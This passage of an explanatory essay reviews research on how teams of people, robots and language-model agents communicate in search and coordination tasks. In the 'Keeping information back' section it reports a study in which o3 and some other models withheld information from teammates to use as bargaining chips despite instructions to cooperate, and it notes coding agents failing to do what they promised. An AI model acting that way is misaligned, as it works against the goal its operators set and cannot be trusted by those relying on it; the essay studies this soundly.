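Butchibabu and colleagues tested these ideas in BW4T with 52 people in 13 teams. Each person received 10 dollars, and the fastest team won another 40. The players sat behind boards that hid them from each other, kept silent and communicated only through the menu of messages. After three practice rounds, every team did all the tasks in random order.

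Harder tasks produced more messages. The last column below divides the average number of messages by the average time.

| Task | Seconds per block | Messages per block | Messages per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six blue blocks | 15.3 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Sixteen blocks in two alternating sequences | 20.7 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Six blocks in five colours, in a fixed order | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.13 |

Messages per block rose 2.4-fold from the easiest task to the hardest, but messages per second rose only about 1.4-fold, so much of the increase came from blocks taking longer.

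Butchibabu and colleagues then compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest and left out the three in between. The fast teams stood idle for 5.7 seconds per block on average, against 10.6 for the slow ones. They also differed in what they sent:

- On the two harder tasks, the fast teams volunteered information at a higher rate and had higher anticipation ratios. On the easiest task, the rate of volunteering didn't differ significantly.
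- On the hardest task, the fast teams sent more messages about blocks that the team still had to deliver (p = 0.039).
- On the easiest task, the slow teams sent more status updates that had no bearing on those blocks, such as "I am in Room A1" (p < 0.01).

Of these results, the researchers present only the one about blocks still to deliver as new, and it is the weakest. They lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017 because they ran several comparisons, but they still describe this difference as significant with a p-value of 0.039. They conclude that teams benefit from communicating their "next goal", but the result also doesn't show that sharing intentions helps more than sharing findings, because these messages include beliefs about where the blocks are.

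These are all correlations among ten teams. Butchibabu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to test whether training people to communicate like the fast teams would make them faster.

Scarce attention could explain the difference in status updates on the easiest task. When the team needs six blue blocks in any order, it helps a player little to be told that a teammate is in A1, since the colour of the door already shows whether an adjacent room is occupied. But a player waiting outside the drop zone may also have more time to send such updates.

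### How often and how well

*Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) uses much more data, combining 150 studies of 9,702 teams. It separates the frequency of communication from its quality. The correlations with performance in the table are corrected for measurement error.

| Measure of communication | Studies | Correlation with performance |
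|---|---|---|
| Quality, all measures | 78 | 0.36 |
| Members build on the information they share | 11 | 0.52 |
| Members share their expertise | 12 | 0.44 |
| Frequency, all measures | 51 | 0.19 |
| Frequency, as estimated by members | 21 | 0.16 |
| Frequency, as counted by researchers | 10 | 0.15 |

Communication quality accounts for about 13% of the variation in performance and frequency for about 4%. Marlow and colleagues take the difference as support for the idea that too much communication adds noise. But their results don't show that volume does harm, because teams that talked more tended to do slightly better.

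The correlation between how often teams communicate and how well they perform varies widely. After allowing for chance, Marlow and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.13 and 0.51, so in some settings teams that talk more do worse. For communication quality the range is 0.19 to 0.54, so better communication goes with better performance in nearly all settings.

The link between communication quality and team performance is less surprising than it sounds, because Marlow and colleagues define quality as the extent to which communication is clear and effective, and effective communication would rarely accompany poor performance. Many of the studies also asked team members to rate communication quality, and people who know their team is doing well may remember its discussions as better than they were. However, the overall link between communication and performance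 didn't depend significantly on whether the performance scores came from the members or from a computer.

A correlation can also miss a curved relationship, which is the pattern that matters most here. Suppose performance rises steadily up to the fifth message and then falls at the same rate, so that a team sending ten does no better than a silent one. If teams are spread evenly between zero and ten messages, the correlation between volume and performance is exactly zero, even though volume strongly affects performance. Marlow and colleagues note that earlier work had found such curves in some cases, but they couldn't test for one because the studies measured frequency in incompatible ways. One used the number of meetings, calls and e-mails in the past week, while another used a scale from less than one meeting a month to more than one a week.

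They had also expected communication to matter more in highly interdependent teams, but the correlation was 0.27 in those teams and 0.39 in less interdependent ones. The difference wasn't significant, and only ten studies looked at teams with low interdependence, so this is very weak evidence against the idea. The difference was clearer between teams that met in person (0.32) and teams that communicated only electronically (0.10).

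Communication overload may also hurt performance less than its name suggests. In *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance*, Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998) found that the amount of communication in management teams predicted both how well a team coordinated and how overloaded it was, but of the two, only coordination predicted success.

### Two people searching one display

Experiments on visual search measure more directly how much talking hurts performance. In *Coordinating cognition*, Brennan, Chen and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people in separate places look for a letter O among many Qs on a screen. Either partner could end the search by answering whether there was an O. Some pairs could talk, some saw a marker showing where their partner was looking, and some had both. For comparison, people also searched alone.

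All three kinds of pair beat people searching alone. The pairs with only the gaze marker were the fastest, taking about half as long as a single searcher, and adding speech to the marker made pairs slower.

To judge how good half the time is, suppose a display has 21 letters, each person checks one letter at a time in random order, and both partners are equally fast.

| Who searches | Mean checks each if there is an O | Checks each if there isn't |
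|---|---|---|
| One person | 11 | 21 |
| Two people who ignore each other | 7.5 | 21 |
| Two people who split the display | 5.8 | 11 |

Two people who ignore each other save no time when there is no O, because neither knows what the other has ruled out. A perfect split nearly doubles the speed whether or not there is an O. Pairs with the gaze marker therefore came about as close to a perfect split as anyone could expect.

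Brennan and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from more than having two pairs of eyes. They paired up people who had searched alone and took the faster time on each display. These simulated pairs were slower than the real pairs with gaze markers. *Labor division in collaborative visual search* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2022) reports that later experiments confirmed this advantage. The evidence for speech is weaker. In one later experiment, pairs who talked beat pairs who searched independently only if the partners could see each other and were friends.

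Imaginary pairs are a weak example of a silent team, though, because they never split the display. Two people who had agreed on "left half, right half" beforehand would match the bottom row of the table without any marker. The marker's advantage over such an agreement would be that partners could adjust the split to their abilities. If one partner is twice as fast as the other, the best split is two-thirds to one-third. But Wahn and Schmitz report that people with gaze markers mostly divide the display evenly whatever their abilities, so they make little use of this flexibility.

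In the experiment, a searcher looks at a letter in order to check it, and the partner watches. Under Balch and Arkin's distinction, this is closer to implicit coordination than to a message, so the result doesn't quite show that communication beats silence. Nor does it quite show that less communication beats more, because the marker conveys a lot of information. The eye trackers in *Shared Gaze in Collaborative Visual Search* (Siirtola, Špakov and colleagues, 2019) deliver at least 30 readings a second, which no talking pair could match. The marker takes little effort to share because nobody has to stop searching to send it.

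Following a partner's gaze marker still takes attention. When both partners have to agree on a target before the search can end, each has to keep checking the marker in case the other has found the target. In *Coordinating spatial referencing using shared gaze*, Neider, Chen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs to find a sniper in the windows of a simulated city. According to Siirtola and colleagues' summary of the results, pairs with gaze markers found the sniper no sooner than pairs who talked, but once the first partner had found him, the second found him faster. In a similar experiment in 2017, shared gaze slowed the search.

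How much communication interferes with a task depends on the channel as well as the amount of information. Wahn and Schmitz describe an experiment in which headphones conveyed the partner's gaze, with a separate tone for each of 21 parts of the screen. People found the target faster with tones than with a visual marker, presumably because listening interfered less with looking. Once one partner had found it, the visual marker was better because it showed the exact spot.

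With a third searcher, each person has more markers to watch. Siirtola and colleagues compared groups of one, two and three people who could share only their gaze. Wahn and Schmitz report that, in this study and a later one, groups of three were faster than pairs, but by less than the extra person should have allowed. The groups of three overlapped more in their searches, perhaps because a rectangular screen has no obvious division into three.

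### When everyone follows the best find

These drawbacks would not matter to a team with unlimited attention, but it could still do badly if its members abandoned their own searches too soon.

Suppose four people are looking for high ground in thick fog. There are two hills, 60 and 100 metres high. Each person starts at a random place and has a 30% chance of being on the higher hill. They can tell which way is up, so each will eventually reach the top of the hill they are on. But the lower hill is steeper near the bottom, so after a few minutes anyone on it is at 40 metres, while anyone on the higher hill is at 30.

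| When they radio their heights | Average height at the end |
|---|---|
| After a few minutes, and all join whoever is highest | 60.3 m |
| Never | 72 m |
| After everybody has reached a summit, and all join whoever is highest | 90.4 m |

If they report early, a single person on the lower hill draws all the others to it. They end up on the higher hill only if all four started there, which has a chance of $0.3^4$, or less than 1%. If they report late, one person on the higher hill is enough, which has a chance of $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. The reports are true in both cases, but early ones do harm because the listeners stop exploring, and because the height someone reaches in a few minutes is a poor indication of the hill's height.

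Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated this kind of problem with many more hills. Each agent had a solution made up of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on the others. If a contact had a better solution, the agent copied it. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own and kept the change if it helped. When all the agents could see each other's solutions, the group improved quickly but then got stuck because they had all settled on the same one. Groups in which solutions spread slowly did worse at first but better in the end. Over medium-length periods, groups with a moderate number of connections did best.

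*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) tested the idea on people and found the opposite. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 looked for the best spot on a hidden landscape, and each player could see the choices and scores of a few others. Groups did better in networks where good finds spread quickly, even though Mason and Watts had designed the landscape to favour slow networks. They attribute the result to how players decided when to copy and when to explore, which depended on the network and on how much better the best spot was than the others.

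Every player in these networks had the same number of contacts, but the networks differed in how many steps separated players who weren't in direct contact. The experiment is therefore good evidence that spreading news quickly can help, but it doesn't show what happens when each person receives more news.

The disagreement may depend on how people copy one another. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance*, simulated fast and slow networks with different copying rules. Slow networks did better when agents copied whoever had the best solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. Varying only the number or speed of messages can therefore produce either result, depending on how the receivers use them.

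Groups that communicate only occasionally can get the benefits of copying without most of the harm. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, gave groups of three people the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Depending on the group, members saw each other's routes in every round, only occasionally, or never. Groups in constant contact had better routes on average than groups with no contact, but found the best route less often. Groups with occasional contact did well on both measures.

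Early reports are safer in a search for blocks than in a search for hills. "Room 7 contains a red block" is as true after one minute as after ten, and looking longer doesn't make the block a better find. Four people may still go to the same place, but the result is a wasted trip, which an intention message can prevent. Honeybees are somewhere in between, because several foragers can use the same patch, so following a dance isn't wasteful, but the Arizona colonies whose dances gave directions brought back fewer new types of pollen.

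### Swarms that hear too much

*When Less Is More* (Talamali et al., 2021) studied how swarms of simple robots that had agreed on the best of several sites adapted when a better one appeared. The robots updated their opinions with variants of the *voter model*, in which an agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Swarms adapted better when the robots could communicate only over a short range. Talamali and colleagues found this with every variant they tried and confirmed it with 50 real robots.

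A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose each of the 50 robots has a 1% chance per step of finding the new site, so that there is one discovery every two steps on average. If all the robots can hear each other, a discoverer is surrounded by robots that favour the old site and gives up the new one after about one step. On average, only half a robot favours the new site at any time. If a short range means that a robot meets a neighbour only every fifth step, a discoverer favours the new site for about five steps, and the average rises to 2.5 robots, not counting any they persuade. Several independent discoverers can then begin to support each other.

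More communication does harm here because the robots treat all opinions alike. Forty-nine messages in favour of the old site may all stem from one visit made before the change. A robot that knew how old each observation was could discard the outdated ones and would have no reason to prefer a short range. This fits the proof that free messages can't hurt an ideal team. A shorter range is an easy substitute for robots too simple to track the age of observations, but it would work poorly where information has to travel far, as when a robot at one end of a building finds a block that a teammate at the other end needs.

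### Why talk and trouble go together

A guest on the podcast MindWorks told Serfaty that good teams talk less than poor ones because they know each other's roles and mention only what is important. In Butchibabu and colleagues' study, which used BW4T, the fast teams volunteered more information on the harder tasks. Both observations could be right about the teams they describe, but neither shows what effect the messages had.

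One reason is that harder tasks can both prompt more messages and take longer. Suppose every message saves exactly two seconds, and a silent team needs 100 seconds for an easy building and 200 for a hard one. If teams send 5 messages in the easy building, where there is little to report, and 20 in the hard one, they finish in 90 and 160 seconds. The slower team sent four times as many messages, although every message helped. In the BW4T tasks, both the messages and the seconds per block also rose with difficulty.

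Comparing teams on the same task removes this problem, but bad luck or weak members can still distort the comparison. Suppose two teams have identical habits. Each makes 3 requests, answers them and volunteers 12 facts, so its anticipation ratio is 15/3 = 5. One team then can't find the last yellow block. Its members ask ten times whether anyone has seen it, and each time someone answers no. The team's ratio falls to 25/13, or about 1.9. A researcher would find that the slower team anticipated less, but its ratio fell because the search went badly.

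*An Analysis of Squad Communication Behaviors during a Field-Training Exercise* compares high- and low-performing US Army squads outside the laboratory. It similarly reports that communication changed significantly after the squads came into contact with a hostile force. Squads could therefore differ in how they talked simply because some met more trouble than others.

Even the choice of unit can create a correlation. Take one team that finishes in 120 seconds and another that needs 200:

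| | Fast team | Slow team |
|---|---|---|
| If both send 24 messages | 0.20 per second | 0.12 per second |
| If both send 0.1 messages per second | 12 messages | 20 messages |

The messages have no effect on speed in either row, yet the fast team has the higher rate in the first and the slow team has the higher count in the second. Butchibabu and colleagues report rates averaging about 0.1 for volunteered messages, which matches messages per second rather than per block. Some of the fast teams' higher rate may therefore result from their speed. The anticipation ratio doesn't have this problem, because the time cancels out. Speed also doesn't explain why the slow teams sent status updates at a higher rate on the easiest task, since being slow would lower their rate.

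To avoid these problems, researchers have to set the amount of communication themselves. The gaze experiments gave pairs different channels, and Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned groups to constant, occasional or no contact. The human version of the heavy-block task in BW4T, where teams did better with selective messages than with full reports, is probably the most direct evidence that more messages can hurt performance in a search-and-retrieve task, though only twelve people took part.

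For teams of people who write their own messages, a researcher could set random limits of, say, 5, 10 or 20 messages per game. A team with a limit of five will try to send its five most useful messages. Raising the limit to ten would therefore show the value of the next five, which are likely to be less useful. It wouldn't show how a team performs if it has never had to choose which messages to send.

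## Whether language-model agents send and use the right information

Agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their own messages, so nobody has to program a rule for each kind of message, as Wei and colleagues had to for their robots. But these agents have to work out what a teammate needs to know and what to do with its reply.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, divide successful communication into three requirements. The message must be *sufficient* for the team to reach the right answer, the sender must *select* the facts that matter, and the receiver must *use* them correctly. A team can exchange many messages and still fail at any of these.

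### Two honest estimates

In their example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one was delivered. The two types are equally likely, and the delivery doesn't depend on the order. The agents want to know whether the customer got the right connector. If each reports its estimate of the probability of a match, both say 50%, whatever they have seen. Both estimates are correct, but sharing them doesn't help the agents find the answer. If they exchange the connector types instead, they know the answer for certain.

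Chu and Shen measure what honest estimates lose as

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer $Y$, $S$ is what everybody knows, $P$ is the agents' estimates and $U$ is the facts behind them. In the connector example, the first term is one bit (a completely open yes-or-no question) and the second is zero, so the estimates lose everything.

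Agents can share their estimates instead of their evidence without losing anything if, given the true answer, one agent's private evidence doesn't depend on another's. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Three agents all see the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, so each agent puts the odds of a fault at $3 \times 7/3 = 7$ to 1, a probability of 87.5%. The team can combine these estimates by multiplying the three odds and dividing twice by the inspection's 3 to 1, which would otherwise count three times. The result is $7^3/3^2 \approx 38$ to 1, or 97%, the same as one agent with all the readings would conclude. Averaging the estimates would leave the team at 87.5%.

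In a harder version of the connector task, the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining estimates in this way gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and forwarding the facts gave it in all 60. The figures were the same for three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 E4B. If a higher rating also satisfies a lower requirement, only 18 of the 64 possible pairs match, so an agent that always answered "no" would do about as well as one that combined estimates.

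A searcher who reports "nothing useful in room 7" makes the same mistake. Ana, for example, may have seen a key there but left it out of her report because she didn't know Ben had found a locked cabinet.

### Asking first

Agents that send facts instead of estimates must choose which facts to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a manual that listed whether each of 16 or 64 error codes meant a machine needed service. Another agent knew which code the machine was showing. The team could deliver only 64 tokens (fragments of words).

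When the manual's entries had to be sent before anyone knew the code, a simple program sent as many as would fit, usually seven, and the team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, the manual holder could reply with the one relevant entry, and both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. These scores understate the difference in how often the right entry reached the reader. The program's message included it in only 29 cases, so most of the 74 correct answers were guesses at a yes-or-no question.

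Asking first helped only because the entries took up so much space. In a compact code, even the 64-entry manual fitted into about 30 tokens, and a team that sent all of it at once did as well as one that asked. Asking also took three model calls instead of one. For Qwen3.5-27B, it reduced the tokens delivered from 61 to 28 but raised the tokens processed from about 4,700 to 12,200. Asking therefore saves resources only when the channel, rather than computation, is the bottleneck.

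Agents also have to ask for the information they need. Gemma left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and its team did slightly worse with the question-and-answer procedure than without it (35 correct against 37). Whenever both the code and the right entry arrived, Gemma answered correctly.

### Clues that nobody mentions

An agent that knows a manual exists can ask for an entry in it, but in the hidden-profile tasks that psychologists use with human groups, nobody knows which clues the others hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

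In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, and that both places are well supplied. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason the tunnel is a bad choice. The group needs all four agents' information to see that it should choose North Hill, which looks worst at first.

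Across 15 models, the newest from 2025, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. On three of the tasks, people also did worse after discussion (38.5%) than with all the facts (60.4%).

To see where the groups failed, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 of the tasks:

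| Correct decisions in % | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Each agent first states everything it knows | 92.6 | 98.2 |
| Two rounds of sharing key facts and doubts, then a vote | 80.0 | 72.7 |

The agents could evidently combine the clues once they had them, so the problem was getting the clues into the discussion. Instructions alone helped much less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 46.7% when told to share everything and 23.3% in ordinary discussion.

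The score in the first row of the table is suspiciously low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% on these 18 tasks, even though Li and colleagues drew 15 of them at random. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than it looks, but scores above 90% are high whatever the baseline.

HiddenBench is also harder than a search in one way, because its agents don't know that they have different information, whereas Ana knows that Ben has been in other rooms. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their score to 36.7%, so not knowing this explains only part of the failure.

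Full disclosure doesn't always lead to good decisions. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks. It cites an experiment in which a language model moderated human groups, and the members shared more information but didn't make better decisions.

### Keeping information back

The HiddenBench agents may not have realised which facts mattered. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested agents without that difficulty. Ten agents running the same model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks to complete, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory listed who held what, and agents could ask for any piece they lacked. They could send pieces without penalty and keep their own copies. All agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

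An ideal team completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which the software did either the asking or the answering automatically, to separate failures to ask from failures to answer. The table shows six of the eight models, all from 2025.

| Tasks completed, as % of the ideal | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
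| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini all did nearly perfectly when the software answered for them, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models had withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3. About 39% of its recorded private thoughts mentioned withholding or bargaining, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A small bonus for each piece sent almost tripled its output.

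The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is much weaker. When agents made their own requests, it answered about 95% of them. Its result fell by two-thirds only when the software requested every missing piece of information from every agent that held it. It may have been unable to handle so many requests.

In Marschak and Radner's team theory, members want the same outcome by definition. These agents had a common goal only because they were instructed to pursue it, and each also had its own revenue, which sending information did not increase. Anyone who builds a team from language models therefore has to check whether the agents want the same outcome.

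### Complete messages, wrong answers

The third requirement is that the receiver uses the information it gets. Chu and Shen tested this with a manual of 1,024 entries. In compact code, the whole manual and the error code fitted into one delivery of up to 256 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B therefore had everything it needed, but it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when it received the same message with eight times the reasoning allowance, and also when it received only the relevant entry with the original allowance. A sender can therefore save the receiver work by selecting well, even if the channel has room for everything. Three errors in 25 are few, but the FullComm agents in StarCraft had a similar problem with complete information.

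*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between coding agents that lack a fact and those that have it but fail to use it. The agents had to adapt to a change they could learn about only from a shared plan. Without the plan, every model, however capable, failed every time. With it, the most capable models always succeeded, and a small one succeeded 60% of the time.

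In longer conversations, agents have to select and use information at the same time. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different information about the ingredients in a kitchen and the guests' tastes, and had them agree on a menu. In another task, a leader and two workers divided up jobs. The table compares teams that talked with a single agent that received everybody's information. The best possible decision scores 100, and an impossible one, such as a menu that needs missing ingredients, scores 0.

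| Talking team / single agent | Menu, tastes as numbers | Menu, tastes as descriptions | Dividing up jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

GPT-4.1 mini could design an excellent menu when it had all the facts, but rarely when it had to get half of them from a partner. GPT-5.1 did not have this problem when tastes were given as numbers, but 40% of its menus were impossible when tastes were given as descriptions.

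Dividing up jobs was an exception, as GPT-4.1 mini did better at it in a team. The team's lead grew when agents could use a program that solves such problems, with the team scoring 68.0 against 44.8 for the single agent. An ideal single agent could never do worse than a team with the same information, but real agents make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion gives them a chance to notice and correct those mistakes.

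All of these teams communicated, so the experiment shows how much they lost by having to pool information themselves, but not how much they gained by communicating. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so newer models with reasoning might do considerably better.

### Five agents and a message board

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could communicate with agents that couldn't, using 13 models, most of them only weeks or months old. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each could test eight inputs per function. All five had the same functions but didn't know it. They worked either alone or with a shared message board, which the instructions mentioned but didn't tell them to use.

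A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting zero scores about 0.5.

| Model | Score alone | Messages per run | Gain with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | .629 | 28.5 | .314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .652 | 27.7 | .113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | .679 | 35.4 | .104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | .582 | 7.1 | .023 |
| Grok 4.7 | .600 | 6.9 | .015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | .617 | 4.8 | .012 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .577 | 0 | .001 |
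| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .583 | 8.2 | .000 |

Argon's score rose from .629 to .943, roughly a tenfold reduction in squared error. It overtook Sol and Astra, which had both scored higher than Argon when working alone. The other five models posted fewer than five messages per run, and their scores changed by about .02 at most.

The number of messages doesn't explain these gains. Argon posted about as often as Sol but gained nearly three times as much, and Astra posted most but gained least of the three. Eichhorn and colleagues plausibly explain the differences by what the agents said and when. In one run, Argon agents asked each other to hold their tests, found out which inputs mattered and then divided up the remaining tests. In a run with the same functions, Astra agents didn't compare results until they had only one test per function left.

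In the terms used for BW4T, Argon's agents shared intentions early, while Astra's shared findings late. Five agents who all test the same eight inputs have only eight data points between them, however much they share, but they have 40 if they agree to test different inputs. This explanation rests on a few runs that Eichhorn and colleagues read closely.

They also gave five of the models 4, 8, 16 or 32 tests per function. Sol and Astra gained most from communication when they had 8 or 16 tests. With 32, the gains largely disappeared, presumably because the agents could manage alone. With four, Sol and Astra gained little, although five agents could have pooled up to 20 data points. Many of their messages were broad requests for advice, and they rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions.

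A third variation changed how many functions the agents had in common. The four models that communicated at all posted more when the functions overlapped, though the effect was clear only for Sol and Astra. With 16 tests, Sol agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before any agent read another's post, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they posted 7.7 more if they had no functions in common and 31.8 more if they had all eight. Sol agents seem to have used their first few messages to test whether further communication was worthwhile. The effect of overlap on scores is harder to interpret, because Eichhorn and colleagues compared every level of overlap with agents working alone on the fully shared set of functions.

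In most runs, Claude Fable 5.1 agents looked at an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. With 16 or 32 tests and all functions in common, no other agent read any of these posts, so they had no effect.

The gains depend on both how willing an agent is to communicate and how well it does so. Opus 5.5 posted nothing, so its score can't show whether communicating would have helped it. All the models also ran at a low reasoning setting. But Sol and Astra shared data without being told to, which suggests that o3's bargaining is a poor guide to how OpenAI's current models behave.

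### Two programmers, one program

Evidence from joint programming is much less favourable to communication. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one new feature each to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies, and the researchers merged the results and tested both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded in about 25% of tasks, around half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

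Removing the message tool did not significantly change the success rate, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messages did make conflicting edits to the same lines by the two agents less common. Agents told each other where they would edit, but not enough about what the code should do. In one case, they agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values that their two features had to use.

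Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures closely. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner wouldn't follow it. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% resulted from unanswered questions or information that wasn't shared. Most of these failures would therefore have remained even if the agents had chosen their messages perfectly.

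Differences between the tasks help explain why the message board helped Argon so much more. An agent can use a colleague's data point directly, and each agent's predictions count separately. When agents write two features for the same program, the features have to work together, so a message helps only if both agents act on it consistently.

Newer systems have exceeded the 25% success rate. *Relic* (2026), which describes a way of organising agents into lasting teams, reports that two of its agents solved 371 of 469 usable CooperBench tasks, or 79%. But better models alone had not closed the gap between pairs and single agents. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a Relic pair 28. Relic's organisation removed the disadvantage of working in a pair, but its lead of two tasks over the single agent is too small to show an advantage.

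In November 2026, separate agents still did worse than one agent with all the information. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of requests that call for different changes to the same code. One agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, did so in 16%. Letting the two agents communicate closed only a small part of the gap. They mostly wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. The agents worked for different people and didn't start with a common goal, so this test is harder than one for a team.

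### Searching a home

*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is another study of search. Two simulated robots explore a home to answer three questions each, such as whether the washing machine is on. They know each other's questions. When one robot sees an object that might be what its partner is looking for, or might be near it, it can send its partner that object's position.

The robots used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to judge what was relevant, and it was often overconfident. Zhang and colleagues therefore used labelled examples from 20 other homes to set a minimum confidence for sending a message. The robots then needed 445 seconds on average, including a second for each message, compared with 594 for a silent team that explored by a simple rule.

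Without the threshold, the robots did about as well with messages as without them. In one home, a robot looking for a red bear cushion went to the wrong room because its partner sent a misleading message. Limiting the number of objects mentioned without choosing the relevant ones didn't help either.

The 25% saving is measured against the better of two silent teams, which makes it more convincing. But neither silent team divided up the home beforehand, and doing so might have achieved part of the saving. A current model might also judge relevance well enough without a threshold.

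*CoCoBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on planning for teams of simulated robots and other embodied agents. Messages generally helped, but less than giving one planner the whole team's observations. The average success rate across all models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained fairly stable.

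### Reporting only to a leader

In some web-research systems, a lead agent splits a question into parts and gives each part to a searcher. The searchers work in parallel and report only to the lead, without communicating with each other. The initial split acts like a convention that keeps them from duplicating each other's work, but the result then depends entirely on what they include in their reports.

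Suppose a user wants a hotel that has a free room and accepts dogs. One searcher finds that five of ten hotels have free rooms, and another finds that five of the ten accept dogs. Two hotels are on both lists. If each searcher reports only one hotel, picked at random from its list, the probability that they name the same one is $2 \times (1/5)^2$, or 8%. If they report their full lists, the lead can identify both suitable hotels. As with the connectors, a summary that makes sense to each sender can leave out information the team needs.

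Letting the searchers talk to each other would save work but hardly any time. Working separately, they make 20 checks in 10 steps. If the first searcher reports each free room as it finds it, the second has to check the rules of only the five hotels with free rooms, for a total of 15 checks. The search still takes about 10 steps because the first searcher has to go through all the hotels. The messages are therefore worthwhile only if five checks take more work than five messages.

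A lead can also help when the parts have to fit together. Among the CooperBench results that *Relic* lists for comparison, the best earlier team with a lead solved 74% of tasks, and the best earlier pair of equals solved 59%. But in a follow-up report on tests with GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) calls the lead a single point of failure, because most of the remaining failures occurred when the lead combined the agents' code incompletely or incorrectly.
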